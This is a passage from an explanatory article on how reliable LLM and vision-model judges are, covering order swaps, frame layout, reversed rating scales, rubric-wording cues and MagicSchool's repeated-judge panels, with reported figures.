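Counting a win only when the judge picks the same output in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did, helps if the judge is otherwise good. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 decided 81% of the pairs, and its agreement with people on decided pairs rose from 84.5% to 89.0%. Qwen3.5 Plus decided only 31% of the pairs and agreed with people on 37% of those, which is worse than guessing.

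### Frame order and layout

Videos and image sequences give a developer more ways to present the same content. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, showed ten vision judges pictures from a simple grid-based game and asked whether the player had completed its task. They then added visual noise, adjusted the colors and contrast, or reversed the order of the frames. There were 1,080 matched pairs of verdicts for each kind of change:

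| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual noise | 59 | 75 | +1.5 points |
| Colors and contrast | 46 | 55 | +0.8 points |
| Reversed frames | 136 | 92 | −4.1 points |

Reversing the frames changed whether the verdict was correct in 21% of the pairs. Some verdicts became correct and others became incorrect, so average accuracy would have hidden most of the changes. None of the 180 comparisons behind these totals was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and some of the changes may be run-to-run variation.

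Layout seemed to matter more. When the judges received the frames as separate images instead of one storyboard, their verdicts changed on 36% of the successful sequences and 26% of the failed ones. The prompt wording and run dates also differed, so layout may not be the only cause.

A judge can pass all these tests by never changing its verdict. In one comparison of the two layouts, GPT-5.4 gave matching verdicts every time but accepted only one of 18 successful sequences. Zhang and colleagues therefore also altered the game so that the same moves led to failure, and checked whether the verdict changed when it should. A developer could likewise pair the "leaping" to "sleeping" test described earlier with one that only adds a border to the photo.

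### Renumbering the scale

The numbers on the scale can also influence a judge. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", but kept the descriptions the same. A program then converted the new scores back by subtracting them from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions should get the same final score either way.

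The researchers compared seven text judges' agreement across the two scales with their agreement when they repeated the original prompt. Even with randomness turned off, judges repeated their exact scores only 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the test set. These are results for three judges on news summaries:

| Judge | Same score on a repeat | Same score on the reversed scale | Drop |
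|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

Reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 cases across seven judges and five test sets. Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally good on the reversed scale, but Gemma's scores are much more consistent when grading is repeated, so reversal lowered its agreement far more.

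This test is deliberately awkward, since people expect 5 to be better than 1 and some would probably make mistakes on a reversed scale too. The drop shows that the judges rely partly on the usual meaning of the numbers, which does little harm when the rubric uses them that way.

For six of the seven judges, reversal changed scores for a summary's coherence or relevance the most, and scores for whether the source supported the summary's claims the least. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge scores more consistently when it can check a criterion against something outside its own judgment. Safety was an exception, since reversal strongly affected its scores even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

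Scores from the two scales can also be averaged. If a caption gets a 4 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one, the 1 converts to a 5 and the average is 4.5. Averaging raised agreement with human grades in 13 of 14 cases, but by no more than 0.04 in rank correlation. Some of that gain may come simply from combining two scores.

### Cues in the wording of a rubric

The wording of a criterion can partly predict the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had one small text judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decide whether medical answers met the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. They trained classifiers to predict its verdicts from the criteria alone. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

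That isn't necessarily a fault in the judge, because few answers will satisfy a criterion that demands an exact drug dose, which makes a "no" easy to predict. The researchers therefore ran two further tests.

In the first test, another model wrote two answers for each criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge got both answers right in 186 of 493 pairs (38%), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It gave both answers the same verdict in 219 pairs and got both wrong in 88.

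Another test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as intended for only 17% of one model's answers and 32% of another's. In most of the remaining cases, the judge's verdict was "no" both times. This evidence is weaker because, for example, an answer that never mentions a dose could fail both a criterion that requires the right dose and one that requires a wrong dose.

Bagaria and colleagues don't claim that the wording caused the verdicts, and a stronger judge might do much better.

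### Unanimous panels at MagicSchool

MagicSchool used repeated judging to reduce false alarms. Its AI judges look for rare faults in AI-written text, such as false claims or excessive praise, and people review the flagged text. A second judge checked 140,000 of these flags and did not confirm 94% of them.

The company now runs many of its judges up to five times on the same text and flags the text only if every run finds the fault. It stops as soon as one run doesn't find the fault, so most texts need about one call. Suppose the runs are independent and a judge wrongly flags a good answer on 10% of them. All five runs would flag that answer only once in 100,000 times. But if the judge detects a real fault on 90% of runs, all five would detect it only 59% of the time.

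To check for missed faults, Rohlfs and colleagues tested the panels on 570 texts written to contain severe, obvious failures, and the panels caught them all. On a separate set of 2,482 test cases, precision rose from 0.6% (24 real failures among 4,002 flags) to 49% (43 among 88) after the changes. However, the team had tuned its judges on those same 2,482 cases, and the results don't show how many milder failures the panels miss.

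The panels don't explain all of the improvement, because the team also chose a judge model for each fault and made many rubrics more lenient, for example by telling the judge to pass anything that was a matter of opinion. The judge for reading level originally flagged 11% of the cases. After the team changed that judge's model and rubric, it flagged none, even though it still ran only once per text.

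A panel also cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. The judge for incomplete answers raised a flag only after five failing verdicts in a row, yet all 20 of its remaining flags were false alarms.
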